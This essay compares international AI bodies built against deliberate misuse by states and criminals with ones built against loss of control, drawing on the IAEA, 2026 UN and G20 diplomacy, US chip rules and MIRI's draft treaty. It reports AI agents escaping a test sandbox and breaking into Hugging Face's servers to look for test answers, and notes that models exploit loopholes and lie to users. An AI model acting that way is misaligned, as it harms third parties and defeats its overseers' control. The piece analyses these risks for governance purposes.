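# Designing international AI institutions around misuse by states versus loss of control

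## Misuse and loss of control as two starting points for an international AI body

Governments, researchers and AI companies have proposed international bodies to oversee the most capable AI systems, but they disagree about what such a body should watch for. Some worry mainly about people deliberately using AI to do harm, and others about AI systems causing harm that nobody intended. These worries call for different kinds of organisation, and the difference is clearest in what an inspector would do.

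If a government secretly trains an AI model to break into its rivals' banks and power grids, the officials who receive an inspector know what the model is for and have every reason to lie about it. Physical evidence, such as an unlisted building with a heavy power line running into it, therefore matters much more than interviews or documents. The inspector checks whether the country left a data centre off its declaration, whether the chips on its inventory match the chips that manufacturers shipped there, and whether a training run, the long computation that produces a model, used more compute (chips and processing) than the government admitted.

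Now suppose a company tests how well its AI agents can hack. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools. The company runs the test in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, but the agents get out and break into another firm's servers. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a similar incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped an internal test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Counting chips would not help an inspector in a case like this, because the company hid none. The inspector would need to learn how the agents got out, what their training had rewarded, how long they ran before a person noticed, and whether the next model will do the same. The engineers may worry about lawsuits and bad press, but they would want these answers too,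 because they did not want the break-in.

The second inspector would do just as badly in the first country. The inspector might find the secret project's safety procedures excellent, but those procedures would not prevent misuse, because the model would be doing what its makers built it to do.

### Why intent separates the categories

Misuse means that a person, group or state deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. A state can buy chips, train its own model and keep its own regulators away from the project, so an international body would have to examine the state itself. Most criminal groups can do none of these things, so they rent access to somebody else's model, steal one, or download a published one. The best ways to stop them are the developer's customer checks and computer security.

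Loss of control is a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Misalignment is a fault in the system itself, which pursues goals that conflict with what its developers or users intended. Either can occur without the other, though people often confuse them. A misaligned model in a well-built sandbox is still under control if staff can see what it is doing and switch it off. In principle, humans could also lose control of a system that is not misaligned. For example, a research team might release a self-copying agent onto the internet to run a harmless errand and find no way to call it back, even though it sticks to the errand.

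Misuse differs from other AI risks in that someone intends the harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sorts catastrophic AI risks along seven dimensions, including intent, and lists different countermeasures for intended and unintended harm. For intended harm, Chin lists checks on who the customer is, detection and disruption of malicious users, stronger security around models, and governance of AI as a dual-use technology, one with both peaceful and harmful uses. For unintended harm, Chin lists only better accountability and analysis of why incidents happened. Chin also objects to the term "threat modeling", which many people in the field use for tracing how a harm might come about. The term comes from computer security and implies that there is a threat actor, which is not true of some AI risks.

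Intent here means human intent, since an AI agent can act much like a criminal even when no person intended harm. In a briefing that Stanciuc quotes, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said the agents in the summer's incidents "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human". When a firm's servers come under attack, it may take weeks to learn whether a foreign intelligence service sent the intruder or a test went wrong somewhere, and any international body would have to decide what to do in the meantime.

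The categories also overlap. A government's secret hacking model could escape its control, and a criminal could release an agent and then be unable to stop it. Intent is therefore more useful for deciding how an institution should begin its work than for predicting how a particular disaster will unfold. Below, an institution's "security mission" means the part of its work directed at deliberate wrongdoers, and its "safety mission" means the part directed at unintended harm.

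### The two halves of the IAEA

Proposals for an AI body draw heavily on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has dealt with civil nuclear technology since 1957. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) finds 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain, and judges that nuclear models dominate among proposals concerned with global catastrophe and international security. The standard objections to the nuclear comparison are that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a type of weapon, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that private firms do much of the research. Hatz replies that the comparison can be instructive even where the domains differ, since it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

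"An IAEA for AI" is still an ambiguous slogan because the IAEA does two jobs that rest on opposite assumptions about the people it deals with.

One of the IAEA's jobs is safeguards, the inspections and accounting it uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept these checks. A state declares its uranium and plutonium. Inspectors measure the material, compare it with the state's records, put seals on containers and cameras in storage halls, and return later to check for tampering. Safeguards are meant to detect diversion early enough for other countries to react, and to deter it through the risk of detection. If the agency's board finds that a state has broken its obligations, it reports the state to the UN Security Council. The procedures are designed on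 the assumption that any state might cheat, so they do not depend on suspicion of a particular government.

The other job is nuclear safety, which took much of its present international form after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, covers civil nuclear power plants on land and relies on peer review. Each member state writes a report on how it keeps its plants safe, and the other members read it, send questions, and discuss the answers at a review meeting, normally every three years. The convention puts the prime responsibility for safety on the plant's licence holder, and it gives no one the power to inspect a plant or punish a state. Separately, a government can invite the IAEA to send a team of experts, many from plants in other countries, to examine a reactor and recommend improvements. These arrangements are based on the assumption that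 operators want to avoid accidents, since an operator that hides a cracked pipe from such a team mainly endangers its own reactor.

The IAEA's safeguards work cannot replace its safety work, or the reverse. A country could account for all its plutonium and still run a dangerous reactor, and a very safe reactor could supply a bomb programme. The agency's "dual mandate" usually refers to a different division, between promoting nuclear technology and controlling it. *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?* (Law and Ho, 2023) discusses that mandate. Safeguards and safety both fall on the control side, which may be one reason why AI proposals so easily blur them.

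### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No international AI inspectorate exists, and no treaty gives foreign inspectors the right to enter a data centre and check what its chips are training. But governments discussed the subject a great deal in the autumn of 2026, and their wording shows which danger they had in mind.

On 23 September the UN Security Council met on AI at France's request. Its first two formal meetings on the subject were in July 2023 and December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the September session as the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control.

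France argued from both loss of control and misuse. Jean-Noël Barrot, the foreign minister who chaired the session, later wrote in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) that France called the meeting because of the summer's accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which showed that models can act outside the limits their designers planned. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France also told the Council that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, and it based the Council's authority over the matter on this risk of misuse. The Council exists to deal with threats to peace, and it has far more experience with threats that people pose deliberately.

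The invited speakers leaned towards loss of control. In a speech, Bengio described a threat "that none of its members would choose" (BNN Bloomberg, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026), which closely matches the assumption behind nuclear safety work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Dario Amodei of Anthropic covered both dangers. He asked states to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing, loss of control and misuse (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026).

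President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, and boasted of the country's lead over China, as ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports. In the Council the next day, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or to constrain it with a new global governance structure. Neither statement starts from state misuse or loss of control, and Kratsios mentioned the latter only to deny that it justified a new institution. The US refusal is broad enough to cover both a safety convention and a force of chip inspectors. It may not rule out every agreement, since the Center on International Cooperation lists "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents" among that week's developments.

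China and Russia did not fill the gap. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that Fu Cong, China's ambassador, warned of major powers seeking "digital hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity". China also wanted technology companies to submit to public regulation. But its main complaint was about exclusion and dominance, which are neither misuse in the sense above nor loss of control. Russia's deputy ambassador started from human control over AI but said that each state should decide on the controls itself, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026) in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language dispatch from the news agency Xinhua. That position accepts the danger but leaves no role for an international inspector.

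Two months later, on 23 November, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that António Guterres, then in the last weeks of his term as UN Secretary-General, used the summit to call on states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk management "within the next year", backed by "independent and credible oversight". The UN's own report, reprinted in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), is softer and says he asked states to "begin discussions". Either way, the plan is modest. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, said before the summit that the framework was neither a treaty nor regulation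 and that countries could use it to build up their own safety arrangements.

The language at Bridgetown mostly fit the safety mission. Guterres spoke of shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and systems that behave in ways their developers did not always anticipate. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another. Such reporting makes sense among operators who fear the same accident, but a state with a secret weapons project would not want to share its near misses. Guterres did raise misuse when he warned that AI was amplifying the threat from cyberattacks, but the organisers had kept military uses, which include the plainest cases of deliberate harm by states, off the agenda. The Security Council took up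 military uses the next day in a meeting on AI and drones in war, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

Britain has gone furthest in putting loss of control first. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

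- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about what they know and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public learn of the risks.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, "kept out of the hands of bad actors".

Misuse appears only in one phrase of the last item. Burnham was also concerned about it, since the same announcement dealt with a recent attack on Britain's work and pensions department that the prime minister thought AI tools had probably enabled. Burnham responded to that threat with domestic measures, including a cyber security bill, a review of every department's defences and more money, but reserved international agreement for keeping humans in control.

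In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can use the presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but only with the support of the United States and China. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. But it has also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). By the institute's account, then, developers could not yet give an inspector the proof needed to check the first guardrail.

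## The case for designing against misuse by states and criminals

People who want an international body to concentrate on misuse point out that deliberate harm has a long record. They can name the groups and governments responsible, and governments have spent decades building tools to counter them. Loss of control has not yet caused a catastrophe, so the remedies for it are much less tested.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest version of the argument. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Their main precedent is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. They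 fear that an AI model could guide a similar group step by step through making a pathogen, which, unlike sarin, would spread by itself. The cult had more expertise than they describe, including trained chemists, and plenty of money, but it had already tried and failed to make biological weapons. This strengthens their argument, because the cult lacked skill in biology, which a capable model might supply.

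Cyberattacks are a more familiar danger. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage against power and water systems, which often run old software that operators cannot shut down to repair. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of state-sponsored attacks and estimates that cybercrime may cost the world around $500 billion a year.

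There is also the political argument that rivals can agree to keep weapons from third parties even when they will not give up their own. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure Russian uranium and chemical weapons under the Nunn–Lugar programme, because neither government wanted terrorists to get them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the same self-interest to apply to AI chips. If the United States guarded its own chips like nuclear material, it would have good reason to urge China to do the same. Limits on the major powers themselves would be much harder to negotiate. Robert Trager, a political scientist quoted in CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*, knew of no case in which major powers agreed to limit a technology they considered vital to their security and could not replace with another.

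Governments can also picture this danger easily, which helps the case. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, concludes from nuclear history that states act together only once they agree that a threat is credible and know what it consists of. Stewart was arguing against an IAEA for highly general AI, since it was still unclear how such a system could lead to catastrophe. But advocates of misuse controls can use the same lesson, because governments already accept that a cult with a pathogen would be dangerous.

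### States as suspects and states as police

"Preventing misuse" can mean two quite different institutions, depending on who the suspect is.

If the suspect is a state, the natural model is nuclear safeguards, under a treaty that gives foreign inspectors a right of entry.

An institution designed to stop criminals can treat governments as partners. The UN Security Council took this approach in Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004 after the exposure of a network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan that had sold nuclear technology to several countries. The resolution requires every state to make it illegal for non-state groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the relevant materials and exports. A committee of the Council has no inspectors, but it reads states' reports on their own laws and finds help for governments that lack money or expertise.

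The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 governments founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, has more leverage. Officials from other countries assess whether a member's laws meet common standards and whether its police and regulators enforce them. The task force then publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses, and banks elsewhere scrutinize business from those countries more closely. A government may therefore fix its laws to protect its economy, even though foreign officials can't inspect its banks.

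An AI body along these lines could set minimum rules for how cloud companies check their customers and how developers protect their models, then assess whether each government enforces them. Governments would probably accept this more readily than foreign inspectors, since most governments already want to catch criminals. But a government could pass every assessment while running a secret hacking project. Likewise, inspectors who count a state's chips would do little to stop a gang that rents a model with a stolen credit card.

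Some cases fit neither design well. North Korea, which has stolen billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, is a state that behaves like a criminal gang, and nobody would rely on it to police itself. Hendrycks and colleagues group terrorists and "small pariah states" together as "rogue actors". That grouping makes sense for a supplier deciding whom to refuse, but it is less helpful to someone designing an institution, who has to know whether the local government will help with an investigation or obstruct it.

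### How "Superintelligence Strategy" would keep AI from rogue actors

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the great powers to disarm, and rely on the threat of sabotage to restrain them. They consider rogue actors too unpredictable to deter, so they try to limit what such actors can do. An attacker needs chips, a model, and a way to make the model help, so they propose a barrier to each.

They call the barrier around chips *compute security*, and its goal is to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. A seller would apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Trusted buyers could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move. Enforcement officers would visit data centres and compare the chips there with the declared inventory. Between visits, cameras designed to reveal tampering would show that the chips had not been moved. Satellite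 images would help find undeclared sites. When an owner retired old chips, officials would verify their disposal to prevent secret resale.

Changes to chips' firmware, the code closest to the hardware, could also do some of this work. A chip can measure how long signals take to arrive from several known places and work out its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country it is in. It could then switch itself off if it had crossed a forbidden border. Manufacturers could also make chips require regular authorisation or connect only to approved chips, which would make it harder to assemble a large secret cluster. The case for this effort rests on a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. Firmware would only reduce the number of working smuggled chips, not eliminate them.

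*Information security* protects a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer and strip out its safeguards. The proposed defences include tighter limits on which staff can reach the weights, better vetting of employees, and warnings from intelligence agencies about hackers' methods. Hendrycks and colleagues aim only to keep out well-funded terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, and think that keeping out a superpower's spies is implausible. Security that strong could take years to build and would drive away Chinese researchers, who make up at least a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies.

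One proposal is an international ban on releasing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. Its proponents worry more about publication than about theft by a superpower, because nobody can recall published weights and terrorists can download them too. This priority is reasonable if criminals are the main threat, but it leaves a large gap for an institution meant to prevent misuse by states, because the most capable states could still steal models they could not build.

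The last barrier, *AI security*, applies when a user reaches a model through its developer's service. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and install "circuit breakers" that interrupt its internal processing when it turns to weapons. Identity checks allow fuller access for real virologists and make it harder for banned users to return under another name. Government testers with classified knowledge of weapons try to get past the combined safeguards. No safeguard catches every dangerous request, so developers use several in the hope that one will catch what another misses. The proposal would make developers presumptively share liability for major harm instead of licensing them, because good practice changes too quickly for most regulators to follow.

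The same part of their strategy includes measures against loss of control, so they do not treat misuse as the whole problem.

### Chip rules and restricted models in 2026

The largest misuse control now in force is an American rule on chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Before then, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could rent them in another country and use them over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, says the rule is meant to close this route (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

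Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to any data centre that they know will supply significant computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Operators must add up the chips in data centres that they run as one system. A data centre that takes on such customers after buying its chips also needs a licence, and one that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days.

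The official reasons given in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) are all about misuse: more effective weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, because the bureau does not think they pose the same threat. It also extends licensing to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if the required reports are filed. A country that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing.

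The pressure on those countries resembles that of the Financial Action Task Force's lists, which also penalize governments for ignoring wrongdoing on their territory. But under the chip rule, the United States alone writes the standard, judges who has met it and imposes the penalty. It is also competing with China in AI, and nobody checks what it does with its own chips.

Washington has not treated chips quite like enriched uranium either. In January 2026 it began reviewing applications to sell some chips directly to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming refusal, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. Conditions for sellers include independent testing in the United States and checks on customers and remote access. The November rule also removed a special export category for model weights, part of a Biden-era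 regulation that officials had never enforced. Controls on chips and on weights therefore moved in different directions within the same document.

Anthropic, a private company, limited access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. It announced on 7 April that the model could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access only to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. By October it had a wider programme with three levels of access, for which security professionals could apply.

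Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the early partners found more than 10,000 serious software flaws, and that about 150 more organisations were joining. Confirming, reporting and repairing flaws had become harder than finding them, and now held up the work. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse. Restricted release therefore gives defenders only a short head start, which they can waste if they cannot repair software fast enough.

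Another difficulty emerged on 12 June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

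Anthropic believed that officials had heard of a jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards. The company replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the trick had exposed only minor, known flaws, and that probably no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). The two sides had no agreed standard for how much a safeguard may fail before a model must be withdrawn. An international body that tested safeguards would need such a standard, and a better way to judge users' intentions than by nationality.

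### Can anyone account for chips and software?

All these measures assume that the system is controllable, that a hostile user is trying to exploit it, and that the user needs something scarce that others can withhold. Identity checks and export licences stop people, but they don't stop a model from breaking out of a test without any hostile person involved, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

Critics have mostly attacked the assumption of scarcity. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something others cannot get elsewhere. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that test. The commentary argues that chips probably do not, because smugglers have reportedly moved advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale, Chinese manufacturers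 may catch up, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed.

Software is even harder to account for. An inspector can discover a uranium theft because material is missing, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. Even when a chip stays where its owner declared it, a customer on another continent can use it, which is why the United States wrote its November rule.

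Defenders can grant much of this, but they reply that, unlike uranium, chips are designed by people, so manufacturers can build in location checks and locks. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and inspectors could probably detect large-scale cheating by examining a random sample. Nuclear controls also "started off really weak and have gotten better over time", Carl Robichaud of the nonprofit Longview Philanthropy told CyberScoop. For example, the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in the 1990s led to agreements that gave the IAEA stronger powers. AI Frontiers itself accepts that export controls delay competitors, so part of the disagreement is about how much that delay helps.

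The reply is much stronger for chips than for software, and therefore stronger for misuse by states than by criminals. A government that wants to train its own frontier model needs thousands of chips, a building and a lot of electricity, and would struggle to hide them all. A gang that wants to run a model someone else has published may need only a single server with eight chips, far below the American threshold, so counting chips will rarely catch it. The gang's access depends on whether developers publish dangerous models and how well they guard the rest, and a single failure can be enough. "All it takes is one person to leak the model", Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told CyberScoop.

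## The case for designing against loss of control

Controls on misuse work by finding people who knowingly break rules, such as those who leak a model, smuggle chips or rent an AI with a stolen credit card. People who would build an international body around loss of control think the worst disaster may not involve anyone like that. A company could declare all its chips, check all its customers and guard its models so well that no spy could reach them, and an inspector looking for bad intent would rightly pass it. The same company could still cause a disaster by training a system that it could not stop.

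The July break-in at Hugging Face fits this pattern on a small scale. Zhong Yan (2026) explains how it happened in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on the website of the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*. OpenAI's researchers had loosened the models' safety restrictions to test how well they could hack, but had not given them internet access. The models exploited a flaw to get online, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers to find it. Zhong compares them to an exam candidate who leaves the room to search the teacher's desk for the answers. In Zhong's account, the models had no malice and were only finishing the task, and nobody at OpenAI wanted them to finish it that way, so an investigation that looked only for intent to harm would have found nothing to pursue.

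Punishment deters people who expect to do something forbidden, so it would not deter a company that sincerely believes its model is safe. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), he argues that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over rivals, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill its builders along with everyone else. If he is right, even a government that cares only about its own power has a reason to want such projects stopped, including its own.

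Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, explain why they expect misalignment. An automated training process sets the hundreds of billions of numbers or more that determine a model's behaviour, and nobody can read a goal off them or adjust them by hand to install a different one. Models already exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' efforts to prevent this. Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive even catastrophic misuse, but might never recover from a system capable enough to take power from people permanently.

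The argument does not require disaster to be likely. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform humans at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. These are guesses about systems that nobody has built, but designing an institution that ignores loss of control means assuming they are far too high.

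### Licensing safe systems or banning unproven ones

Two designs follow from this premise. The *assurance design* allows development if developers can show that a system is safe. The *prohibition design* bans systems that nobody can yet show to be safe.

Other dangerous industries already use assurance. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require offshore operators to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an installation is acceptably safe. The regulator must accept the safety case before the installation can operate.

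For AI, governments would first agree on standards, such as which tests a developer must run and how much risk is tolerable. The developer would then write a safety case for its model, in which it might argue that the model lacks the skill to escape or that the safeguards would hold if it tried. Independent experts would look for flaws in the argument. If they were satisfied, a regulator would grant a licence, perhaps on condition that the model had no internet access, and could withdraw the licence after an accident. National regulators could do most of this work while an international body checked that they all applied the same standards.

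Some parts of an institution designed against loss of control already exist. In September 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked the British government about its talks with other countries on regulating superintelligence. The government replied that Britain regulates most AI at the point of use, through its existing regulators, and chairs an international network on measuring and evaluating advanced AI, whose members include the United States, the EU and France (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Such a network can help governments agree on tests, but it cannot refuse licences.

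Licensing and a ban both put the burden of proof on developers. If no developer could meet a strict licensing standard, the regulator would have to refuse every application, which would amount to a ban. Supporters of the two designs disagree about whether regulators can be trusted to recognise a safe system, and about how long regulators can safely wait before deciding.

Scher and colleagues reject licensing because nobody, "including regulators or an international standards body", knows how to align advanced AI with human values. They also want development to stop before a dangerous model exists. Once a company has trained one, the company or a thief could run it anywhere, so governments would have to police every use of AI as well as training. Scher and colleagues compare continuing to driving towards a cliff in fog, because nobody can predict exactly what a model will be able to do before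 it is trained.

Supporters of assurance can reply that a licence could also cover the training run, and that engineers learn to make systems safe partly by building and testing them. A ban would give up that knowledge along with the medical and economic benefits of better AI. The reply works best while each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, so that people survive any mistakes and can learn from them.

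### The MIRI draft agreement

MIRI has written the prohibition design as a fifteen-article treaty, published in November 2025. The treaty would forbid its members to develop superintelligence or let anyone on their territory do so. It would stay in force until researchers had solved the alignment problem and governments had dealt with other dangers such as misuse, which MIRI thinks could take decades.

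An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with only the United States and China as members at first. It would set the budget and overall policy, approve short-notice inspections, and appoint a Director-General to run the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would do the daily work. Council decisions would need consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's actions. In an emergency, the Director-General could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

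An earlier version was much closer to a UN agency. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* provides for a council of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected countries. The council would decide most matters by majority vote. The later draft gives up that breadth to gain speed and the consent of the two countries without which the treaty would be pointless.

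The main limits apply to training, and MIRI expresses them in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that a training run uses.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |

For a monitored run, the developer would hand over its code and give inspectors supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques from an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying. It could also make exceptions to the limits for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

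The ban would cover training runs smaller than those behind models already in public use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models, many of which anyone can download, but the separate limit on further training is meant to keep them from making those models much more capable.

To enforce these limits, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. The threshold in the American chip rule of November 2026 is nearly fifty times higher. The cluster limit is based on how long cheating would take. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed, with low-precision arithmetic, perform about 1.6×10¹⁶ operations a second. They would take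 two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which is probably too slow to be worth the risk of discovery. But they would reach 10²² in about a week, so the limit is much more effective at enforcing the ban than at enforcing the monitoring.

At declared sites, inspectors would use cameras, measure power use and rerun declared computations to check that nobody was training a forbidden model. They could also slow the connections between groups of chips, since large training runs need far more communication than ordinary use does. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory onwards. Scher thinks this is feasible because he estimates that about three factories make all the main processors for AI chips.

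Limits on chips would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to train better models with less computing power. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. Some work would continue under supervision, but funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work would also be banned. Officials would interview researchers and track their employment, and could place auditors inside organisations that used to do AI research. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. The nearest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret by default, even when a private citizen had produced it.

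Sanctions and, as a last resort, military force stand behind all this.

### Arms-control checks for an accident

The draft is meant to prevent a disaster that nobody wants, but most of its mechanisms come from treaties between enemies. MIRI's *Summary* traces the opening ban to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the short-notice inspections to the Chemical Weapons Convention. It traces the chip declarations and inspections to START I, which cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals.

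Under the draft, anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", but the commentary says that the agreement must be strong enough to prevent superintelligence from "being made accidentally". The presumption means that inspectors who find an illegal training run can treat deliberate and accidental cases alike, because they do not have to work out what its owner intended.

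The United States and China might both fear losing control of AI and still suspect each other of cheating. Each could worry that the other underrates the danger, or hopes to get ahead and stop just before losing control. MIRI expects each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so its proposal does not rely on voluntary declarations. The tools inspectors need depend much more on the rule they enforce and how far the members trust each other than on the danger that led governments to write the rule.

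The assurance design is motivated by the same fear as the MIRI draft but would need very different inspectors, who can judge whether an engineer's argument is sound. The Financial Action Task Force uses peer review to fight criminals, and governments use the same method to check nuclear safety. The IAEA uses suspicious inspectors to catch deliberate wrongdoing and friendly reviewers to address accidents, but that is therefore only one possible arrangement.

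Designing against loss of control affects whom the rules cover. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons, and American chip controls are lighter for trusted buyers. The MIRI draft makes no exception for trusted developers of superintelligence, because good intentions would not make the system any safer. Its rules apply equally to the two governments in charge.

### Who supports a ban in 2026

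In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely. The signatories included Susan Rice, a former Democratic national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser.

ControlAI, a campaign group founded by Miotti, has taken the idea to parliaments. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that pre-release testing and export controls both fall far short because they treat AI as a tool that people wield, whereas a superintelligent system would pursue its own objectives. He wants the United States to ban the development of superintelligence at home and then negotiate a treaty with inspections. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), published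 in September, he urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

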